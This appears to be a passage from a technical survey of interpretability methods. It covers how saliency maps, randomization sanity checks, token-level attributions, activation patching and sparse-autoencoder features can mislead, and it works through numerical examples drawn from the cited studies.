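$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $R^{l+1}$ is the value arriving at a unit and $f^l$ is the unit's activation. If the values 3, −2 and 5 arrive at three units and only the first two units were active, the gradient passes on 3, −2 and 0, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 3, 0 and 0. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Guided Backpropagation seems to recover part of the input image.

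"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also shows why a map from an untrained convolutional network can look like a drawing of edges. Its example network slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which nearby units are active. In a flat area the units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. If a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, 1 and −2 slides over a row with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and the end values continue on both sides, the two units beside the step from 1 to 5 switch off. The gradients are then 1, 1, −1, −2, 2, 3, 1, 1, so the step stands out even though the weights are untrained.

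Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel:

$$E_{\text{guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{guided backprop}}$$

Multiplying a coarse map by a Guided Backpropagation map is meant to give it pixel-level detail. Suppose one cell of the enlarged coarse map has the values 5, 7, 7, 5, and the Guided Backpropagation map has 0, 3, 0, 1 at the same pixels. The product is 0, 21, 0, 5. If random weights halve the coarse scores and the Guided Backpropagation map stays the same, the product becomes 0, 10.5, 0, 2.5. The two products look identical after each is divided by its maximum. Even a flat coarse map of 6, 6, 6, 6 gives 0, 18, 0, 6, where the same pixel has the highest value.

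The enlarged Grad-CAM map changes slowly from pixel to pixel, so nearly all the detail within a cell of the coarse map comes from Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM can still remove the edges in a whole region by scoring it zero. A Guided Grad-CAM picture that shows a dog's whiskers may therefore be informative about the region around the muzzle, but the whiskers would probably appear with an untrained network too, so multiplying the two maps creates false localization. Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison by multiplying a photograph by the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model. The result looked much like the maps from both guided methods.

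### Absolute values and shared zeros

Integrated gradients led to a dispute about how to measure similarity. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), concluded that random networks produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note About* (2018) that for integrated gradients on MNIST, the similarity came from the analysis. They co-invented integrated gradients, but other researchers can easily check their argument.

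Integrated gradients with a black baseline give a black pixel a score of exactly zero in every network, trained or random. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Taking absolute values makes all of these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both the trained and random networks' maps, which creates a strong rank correlation even if the remaining scores are unrelated.

Sundararajan and Taly demonstrated this with two random lists of 784 positive numbers, one number for each MNIST pixel. When half the entries were zero in both lists, the rank correlation was above 0.8. The effect also has a simple formula. If a share $p$ of the entries is zero in both lists and the others are independent, then for long lists

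$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Maps from two unrelated networks would therefore appear to match almost perfectly on an MNIST digit.

Keeping the signs removes the effect. The zeros then lie in the middle of the ranking, with negative scores below them and positive scores above, so the shared zeros no longer push the correlation up. The table gives Sundararajan and Taly's results for integrated gradients, averaged over 50 images:

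| Scores compared | Rank correlation between trained and random network |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0.0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input. In a random network the slopes are effectively random, but both maps multiply their slopes by the same brightness values. A bright pixel in the middle of a pen stroke therefore tends to get a large magnitude in both maps, and a faint pixel at the stroke's edge tends to get a small one. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied an image by different sets of random numbers, compared the products in pairs, and found an average correlation of 0.424, close to the level the networks reached.

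They made the same point about the pictures. When they showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a digit 8 flipped from one sign to the other as the network became random. The sum of the scores also approached zero, but scaling each map separately hides this. They cautioned that these results don't prove integrated gradients trustworthy.

The final version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper reports rank correlations with and without signs, confirming that the signed correlation falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random, while the unsigned one stays high. SSIM and HOG, which they computed on ImageNet with the signs kept, also reflected the visual similarity. They therefore describe a conflict between the numbers and the visual impression, rather than counting integrated gradients among the clear failures, and conclude that inspecting maps by eye is unreliable.

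By this point the two sides largely agreed that the signed scores depend on what the network learned, while a picture of their magnitudes mostly shows the input. Sundararajan and Taly's objection is decisive for a developer who works with signed scores. It is less relevant to someone looking at the usual overlay of absolute values, who could still mistake an untrained network's map for a trained one's. Shared zeros can't explain the bird either, because usually few pixels in a photograph match the baseline exactly.

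### High similarity between smooth maps

Grad-CAM had SSIM values as high as those of the two methods that failed, but Adebayo and colleagues still found that its maps responded to the weights. The formula for SSIM suggests why. For a small window in maps $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2ab}{C_1 + a^2 + b^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C_2 + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

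where $a$ and $b$ are the average scores in the two windows, var is the variance and cov the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. For maps that run from −1 to 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0036.

Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged coarse map hardly changes over that distance. Suppose two maps change by 0.01 per pixel across a window, but in opposite directions. Each has a variance of 0.0002 and their covariance is −0.0002, so the second factor is 0.0032/0.0040, or 0.8. For two rough maps with opposite patterns and a variance of 0.04 each, the factor would be −0.91. The smooth maps score high even though they change in opposite directions, because $C_2$ is much larger than their variances. In windows where Grad-CAM's ReLU has set both maps to zero, the SSIM is exactly 1.

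*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) reports SSIM values that fit this explanation. On chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, the average SSIM after full randomization was 0.25 for plain gradients, 0.43 for Grad-CAM, 0.57 for SmoothGrad and 0.81 for XRAI. XRAI fills whole segments of the image, and those segments don't depend on the network. These values don't show how much of the similarity comes from a map's smoothness and how much from its insensitivity to the weights.

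Cosine similarity has a related weakness when all the scores are positive. The pairs (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) have opposite orders but a cosine of 0.98. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) compared maps from trained and fully random medical-image classifiers and found an average cosine of 0.963 for the model's built-in explanation. By cosine alone, the method would have failed the randomization test badly, but the rank correlation was negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

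Thresholding the maps can have the opposite effect. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports a correlation of 0.278 between the masks of trained and random networks, but an overlap of 0.042 after thresholding at 0.5. Two unrelated masks that each cover a tenth of an image would overlap by about 0.05. A low overlap may therefore occur just because both masks are small, and it hides the moderate similarity that the correlation shows.

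### Noise and surviving layers

A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would pass the weight test perfectly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a general version of this. If the covariance between two maps isn't negative, their expected SSIM is lowest when they are uncorrelated, and it is then at most

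$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}.$$

With variances of 0.04, this limit is 0.043. Similar proofs cover rank correlation and squared error. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the test can't show whether their low similarity after randomization comes from the new weights or from the noise. Noise doesn't lower the similarity of an enlarged coarse map in this way, because its neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

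*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows how easily passing a randomization test becomes a design goal. It modifies input × gradient so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappears when the network has been trained on random labels. Adding noise to the map would also have erased the outline, so its disappearance doesn't establish that the modification is a real improvement, though it may be.

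Binder and colleagues also object to starting at the output, because the lower layers then keep their learned filters for most of the cascade. If these filters don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to contribute the most after randomization. Suppose two groups of equal size feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

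Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then change little, but a method whose map changed a lot would score better on the test. Grad-CAM maps are also limited in how much they can change. When only the layers above the activation maps are randomized, the activation maps stay the same and only their weights differ.

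Even the scaling of the maps can affect the result. Adebayo and colleagues' scaling depends on each map's most extreme score, which may come from a single pixel. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared score. If one score in a map of 50,000 scores of 1 is raised to 10, dividing by the maximum shrinks the other scores tenfold, while Binder and colleagues' method shrinks them by only about 0.1%. The choice of scaling affects SSIM and squared error but not rank correlation.

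A further test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and tracked the classifier's confidence. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, although it does worse under randomization. The test may favour Guided Backpropagation, however, because blurring a patch mainly removes edges. A map of edges therefore gives high scores to the patches where blurring lowers confidence most, whether or not the map depends on the model.

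Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model does. They recommend using the randomization test only to get a yes-or-no answer, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Photographs of a single object

A method may fail a randomization test mainly because of the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding, because the choice of task determines both what the model learns and which images researchers test it on. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the middle, may cause the same problem.

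They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network's map should differ from a random network's. In one task, each image showed a digit, sometimes with an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

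In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit or the shape depending on the task. It highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on the pairs, but both photographs for a random network. Plain gradients did the same. These results are good evidence against the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, though they rely on inspecting maps by eye. They aren't evidence that the fine lines within the espresso cup depend on the learned weights, because the model can affect which region a map highlights while the pixel detail still comes from the image.

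### Revisions from 2024 to 2026

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the weight test in two ways. Its Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing maps, and it randomizes from the bottom layer up. The SSIM of gradient-based methods then rose sharply, which supports Binder and colleagues' point about noise. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

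Their Efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into a histogram and measures the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the map of the trained network, $\hat e$ is the map of the fully random one, and $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. This version assumes that a random network should give a less orderly map. It ranked Guided Backpropagation above gradient-based methods, reversing the original result. But a histogram doesn't record positions, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged. This version is therefore even less a test of localization than the original.

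Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested produced maps that changed to some degree under randomization, so every method passes if the test is scored yes or no. The original test and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 for reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rankings of the methods are therefore much less certain than the finding that the maps change.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies models of the Earth system, computes integrated gradients for a trained model and five random ones. It compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps, and also compares the random models' maps with each other to account for the similarity that comes from the shared input and architecture. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than those were to each other. If the two similarities had been equal, the trained model's maps would have been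 no more distinctive than those of another random network.

Other recent studies still make choices that can decide the result:

- *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation. If every score switched sign, the correlation would be −1 and the measured change zero.
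- *Playing the network backward* deliberately leaves out SSIM, because it can stay misleadingly high. It keeps the rank correlation of absolute values, which has a floor of its own for methods that multiply by the input.
- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three layers of a VGG16. One of its own methods, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00. That shows a lack of dependence on those layers, but not on the rest of the network.

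The depth of randomization also matters in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease. SmoothGrad pointed to leaf lesions more often than Grad-CAM did, but its maps changed less when the classifier was randomized, with a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.39. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. But all the feature layers were still trained at that stage. When the whole network was randomized, the correlations were 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. With only 40 images, that gap is weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

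### An upside-down map would pass

Suppose a programming error turned every Grad-CAM map upside down, so that evidence from a dog's head appeared at its feet. The error would flip the maps of both the trained and the random network. Rank correlation and cosine similarity compare matching pixels, and SSIM compares matching windows, so all three would give the same values as before. The faulty method would therefore pass the randomization test as the correct one did, even though its highlights were misplaced.

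Less obvious localization errors can go undetected for the same reason. Bilinear enlargement, for example, moves attribution mass out of a cell in both maps. Grad-CAM also passed the test, but in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment it highlighted a strip that the network could not use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

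Passing the weight randomization test shows that the picture depends on what the network has learned. To check whether the highlights are in the right place, researchers need inputs with regions they know are irrelevant. The weight test can still help locate a fault in the pipeline if they run it on both the raw scores and the finished pictures, using the same measure and several random networks. If the raw scores differ between the trained and random networks but the finished pictures are similar, the similarity comes from the postprocessing.

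## Highlighted words and layers in language models

Explanations of text can have postprocessing problems too, although a sentence needs no upsampling. Language models don't process words as such, and most explanations colour the words instead of printing the numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues set text aside in a footnote to their 2019 paper because a program can report one attribution number per word without a picture, which they said avoids the problems of image maps.

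### From tokens to words

A language model reads *tokens*, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, but rarer words may be split into several. The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. In the standard version of BERT, a widely used text model, the list has 768 entries. Gradients and integrated gradients give each entry its own score, so a program must combine a token's 768 scores into one before it can colour the token.

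Adding up a token's scores keeps their signs, but taking the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, discards them. If one token has scores of 3 and −3 and another has 1 and 1, the sums are 0 and 2 but the norms are about 4.2 and 1.4, so a different token ranks highest under each rule.

The program then has to merge tokens into words. Take a classifier that labels the review "The ending was unforgivably slow" as negative, and suppose that the vocabulary splits "unforgivably" into "un", "forg", "iv" and "ably":

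| Word | Token scores | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ending | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| was | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| unforgivably | 0.12, 0.16, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| slow | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Summing makes "unforgivably" the most important word, and averaging makes it "slow". The network and its token scores are the same in both cases.

For integrated gradients, summing is better justified than averaging. The token scores add up to the change in the output, here 1.00, and summing preserves that total, while averaging reduces it to 0.61. Gradient norms have no such total to preserve. If every token had a norm of 0.1, summing would make "unforgivably" four times as important as "slow" only because the vocabulary has no single token for it.

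Scaling each sentence separately hides how strong the evidence was, as it does with images. Highlighting only the top *k* words, like a percentile cut, marks the same number of words in every sentence. With $k = 1$, only "unforgivably" or "slow" is highlighted in the example, and the reader can't tell that the other word scored nearly as high.

### How people read coloured words

Readers may misjudge what the colours mean even when every word's score is accurate. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. They coloured the words at random to separate the effect of the colours from that of the words themselves, then asked how important one word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

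Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. They were lower in longer sentences and depended on how a word's colour ranked against those of the other words. People also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that their ratings partly reflected which words they would have relied on themselves.

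The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people and in an English study with 60 people that used real integrated gradients. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect. When words are coloured, the effect could add to the bias from summing token scores, since long words tend to have more tokens.

Neighbouring words also affect how people interpret highlighting. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. They divided all their model-based scores by 0.405, the highest in the whole set, to avoid separate scaling. With random scores, a strongly coloured left neighbour raised the rating of a moderately coloured word if the two formed a phrase, like "New" and "York", and lowered it if they were unrelated. With scores from SHAP, a method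 that estimates Shapley values, the effect within phrases came from the right neighbour instead, so it is uncertain which side matters. The evidence that neighbours affect ratings at all is stronger, because they did so in both experiments.

The footnote therefore holds for a list of numbers accompanied by an explanation of how the program merged the tokens, but not for coloured sentences.

### Randomization tests on text

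Two teams applied the weight randomization test to text classifiers in 2021 and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise positive and negative film reviews, then randomized it layer by layer from the top. The integrated gradients changed at the first step, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores stayed close to zero. In images, multiplying by the input preserves the outline of the object. Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that embeddings have no comparable outline, and that positive and negative scores largely cancel when summed across the entries of each embedding. They checked the result on only ten examples.

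Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used four text models and four datasets. They trained each classifier twice, with different random starting weights for the *head*, the layers on top that turn the model's output into a label. They also made a version with an untrained head. Then they compared the top 25% of tokens by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the similarities in percent were:

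| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random selections of 25% of the tokens in a long text would score about 14. For the three gradient methods, using an untrained head changed the highlighted tokens only slightly more than retraining did.

Unlike Kokhlikyan and colleagues, Zafar and colleagues left everything below the head intact. This can't fully explain the different results, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues found low similarity as soon as they had randomized the top layer. How each study combined embedding entries into a token score probably matters more. Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the entries, while Zafar and colleagues took the L2 norm. If a new head reversed the sign of every gradient, each sum would change sign and the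 cosine similarity would be −1, but the norms and the top 25% of tokens would stay the same. Discarding the sign can make two different networks look alike, as with the absolute values of integrated gradients on handwritten digits. SHAP gives each token a single signed number and needs no norm, which may be part of why it changed most.

Zafar and colleagues had a reason for choosing the norm. In another test, they deleted tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. In most cases, this took far fewer deletions when they ranked tokens by the norm than when they ranked them by gradient multiplied by input. But using the norm probably hurt the results on the randomization test.

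Zafar and colleagues also ran the deletion test on classifiers with untrained heads. Every method still beat random scores, and on one dataset SHAP needed little more than half as many deletions as random scores did. An untrained head still computes a definite function of the text, and a good explanation should find the words that change its output. So although Zafar and colleagues count this result as a failure, it is better read as a warning that a good deletion score doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

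*More Than Words* (2021) repeated the tests with whole sentences as the units. In 10 of 12 cases, the trained and untrained versions agreed less on the top 25% of sentences than on the top 25% of tokens, which the paper counts in favour of sentences. Part of this difference may arise because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. In a text of eight sentences, the top 25% is two sentences, and two random pairs share no sentence 54% of the time, so the median similarity by chance would be zero. For hundreds of tokens, it would be near 14%.

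### Copying activations from one run to another

Researchers also use heat maps to show which layers of a language model matter. The rows are usually tokens and the columns are layers, and the scores often come from *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

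1. The model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the program saves its activations.
2. The model processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the program replaces the activations of one component with the saved ones.

If the answer moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the component carried information relevant to it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, which corrupts the prompt differently, by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. They used it to argue that models recall facts mainly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

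Patching is an intervention, so a positive score is stronger evidence of an effect than a gradient or an activation is. The program still has to turn the model's output into a score, and this step alone can sharpen the map. One option is the change in the probability of "Paris". Another is the *logit difference*, LD, the raw score of "Paris" minus the raw score of "Rome", scaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

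$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and the only other possible answer is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. One patch raises it to −2 and another raises it to 0. The patches close 25% and 50% of the gap between the runs, so the second looks twice as strong. Measured in probability, they raise "Paris" from 1.8% to 11.9% and 50%, respectively, so the second looks almost five times as strong.

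Zhang and Nanda found a difference of this kind in the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL. They compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping the subject, the ratio was 4.33 in probabilities and 1.22 in logit differences. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of score determined which tokens seemed to matter more. Noise also produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. This difference arises because the model processes a different input, not because of how the results are displayed. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend swapping where possible.

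### Patching a window of layers

Meng and colleagues restored a window of several neighbouring layers at once and plotted the joint effect at the middle layer. To see how this changed the map, Zhang and Nanda also restored each layer separately and added up the effects over the same window. They patched MLP layers, which process each token position on its own, at the last token of the subject.

With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, as in the original study, the single layers had only a weak peak, around layer 15. The joint effect peaked at 1.40 times the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for windows of 5 and 1.59 times for windows of 10. With the other scores and corruptions, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum.

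Adding up single-layer effects is a kind of blur. If five neighbouring layers have effects of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the sum at the middle layer is 0.09, three times the original peak, but it adds no new information about the model. Joint patching instead runs the model again with several layers restored together, so the part of the peak that exceeds the sum comes from the model's response to that intervention.

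Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the excess. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from passing between its layers, or the layers may together carry out a computation that none of them can do alone. In the second case, the joint effect would be real, but patching one layer at a time would miss it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the simple example of a component that works only if both A and B have their clean values. Restoring either alone does nothing, but restoring both recovers the answer.

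The plot can still show the effect in the wrong place. Suppose A is in layer 15 and B is in layer 17. A window of five layers contains both only if its centre is layer 15, 16 or 17. The plot then shows a plateau centred on layer 16, which contributes nothing to the effect. Taking the centre of the plateau as the source of the effect would be false localization, even though every number in the plot is correct.

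Running the experiment in reverse, by copying corrupted values into a clean run, can reveal the effects of single layers. If the model needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the answer. But if either would be enough, corrupting one changes nothing because the other is still enough. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that copying clean values tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted values tests what the model needs to maintain it. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, using windows only when the single-layer effects are small, and then describing the result as the joint effect of the window.

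### The top examples of a feature

Another kind of text display shows what one internal *feature* responds to. The features usually come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the activations $x$ of one layer as a sum of learned directions:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The autoencoder may have tens of thousands of directions $d_j$, but only a few activations $z_j$ are nonzero at any token. Its *encoder* computes the activations, and its *decoder* contains the directions. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept, such as legal terms.

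To show what a feature means, a typical display lists the passages where it was most active and colours each token by its activation. The activations are divided by the feature's maximum, so weak and strong features look alike. Showing only the top examples also leaves out most of the activations: if a feature is active at 100,000 tokens, 15 examples show at most a few hundredths of a percent of them. Those examples may all concern deadlines while the weaker activations have no common theme. Network Dissection's labels similarly describe only a unit's strongest responses.

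The coloured token can also mislead, because it marks where the feature was active, which may not be where the evidence is. In models like GPT-2, the activations at one token can depend on every token before it, so a highlight on "it" may reflect a phrase earlier in the sentence. A cell with a large receptive field can mislead in the same way.

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each feature from its top examples, then test whether a model can use the description to predict where the feature is active. The test passages usually include weaker activations, which helps catch some descriptions that fit only the top examples. But a good score shows only that the description matches the highlights, not that the model being studied learned the concept or uses it.

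### Features from random language models

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. In its example, parts of a completely random BERT correlate with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. A statistical correction would remove those weak correlations. According to the paper, the harder cases are results that clearly beat chance but do no better than those from a randomized network.

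Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of those models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, even if the token had occurred before.

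A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. A language model was then given passages with marked tokens and used the description to judge whether the marks were correct. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

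The control result may arise because a random network still gives the same token a similar internal vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a direction for "file" or "nature" even though the network has learned no computation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models and stayed low in random ones. They conclude that the usual scores don't capture how abstract a feature is, but say the result doesn't show that autoencoders are useless on trained models.

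Interpretability researchers made much the same point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter noted that single-token features are the easiest to describe, and that all three random-model features they looked at in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Others recalled that Anthropic had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023. When the model's weights were random, its researchers found many single-token features but could make little sense of the rest. These replies defend the features of trained models but don't answer the criticism of the scores, because a developer still can't tell from a high average score which kind of feature the autoencoder has found.

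### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead and left the language model, Gemma-2-2B, unchanged. They froze the decoder's directions at their random initial values in one baseline and the encoder's in another. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its initial value at 0.8 or higher.

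The soft-frozen version performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. With one common design, the descriptions predicted a feature's activity with an accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training. With another design, the soft-frozen version captured 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85%. It matched or exceeded the fully trained version on a causal test that edits one fact about a city and checks that other facts stay the same.

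Soft-frozen directions can learn a great deal, so their good scores are weak evidence that random directions would do as well. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary has 73,728 directions. If those directions were uniformly random, the one nearest to a given concept would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. A soft-frozen direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point.

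The strictly frozen baselines are more informative, although half of each autoencoder was still trained. Full training clearly beats them on three of the four tests. They captured only 58% and 60% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on the causal test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions with accuracy above 0.7.

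The exception was a test that looks for the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. At one setting, a frozen decoder and full training both scored 0.70, and a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. A display that shows only the best match for "French text" has the same weakness, because the reader doesn't see how many features the program searched.

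They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions to check the features themselves. When all directions were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs captured about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, the fourth design found 43%, while the other three found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.
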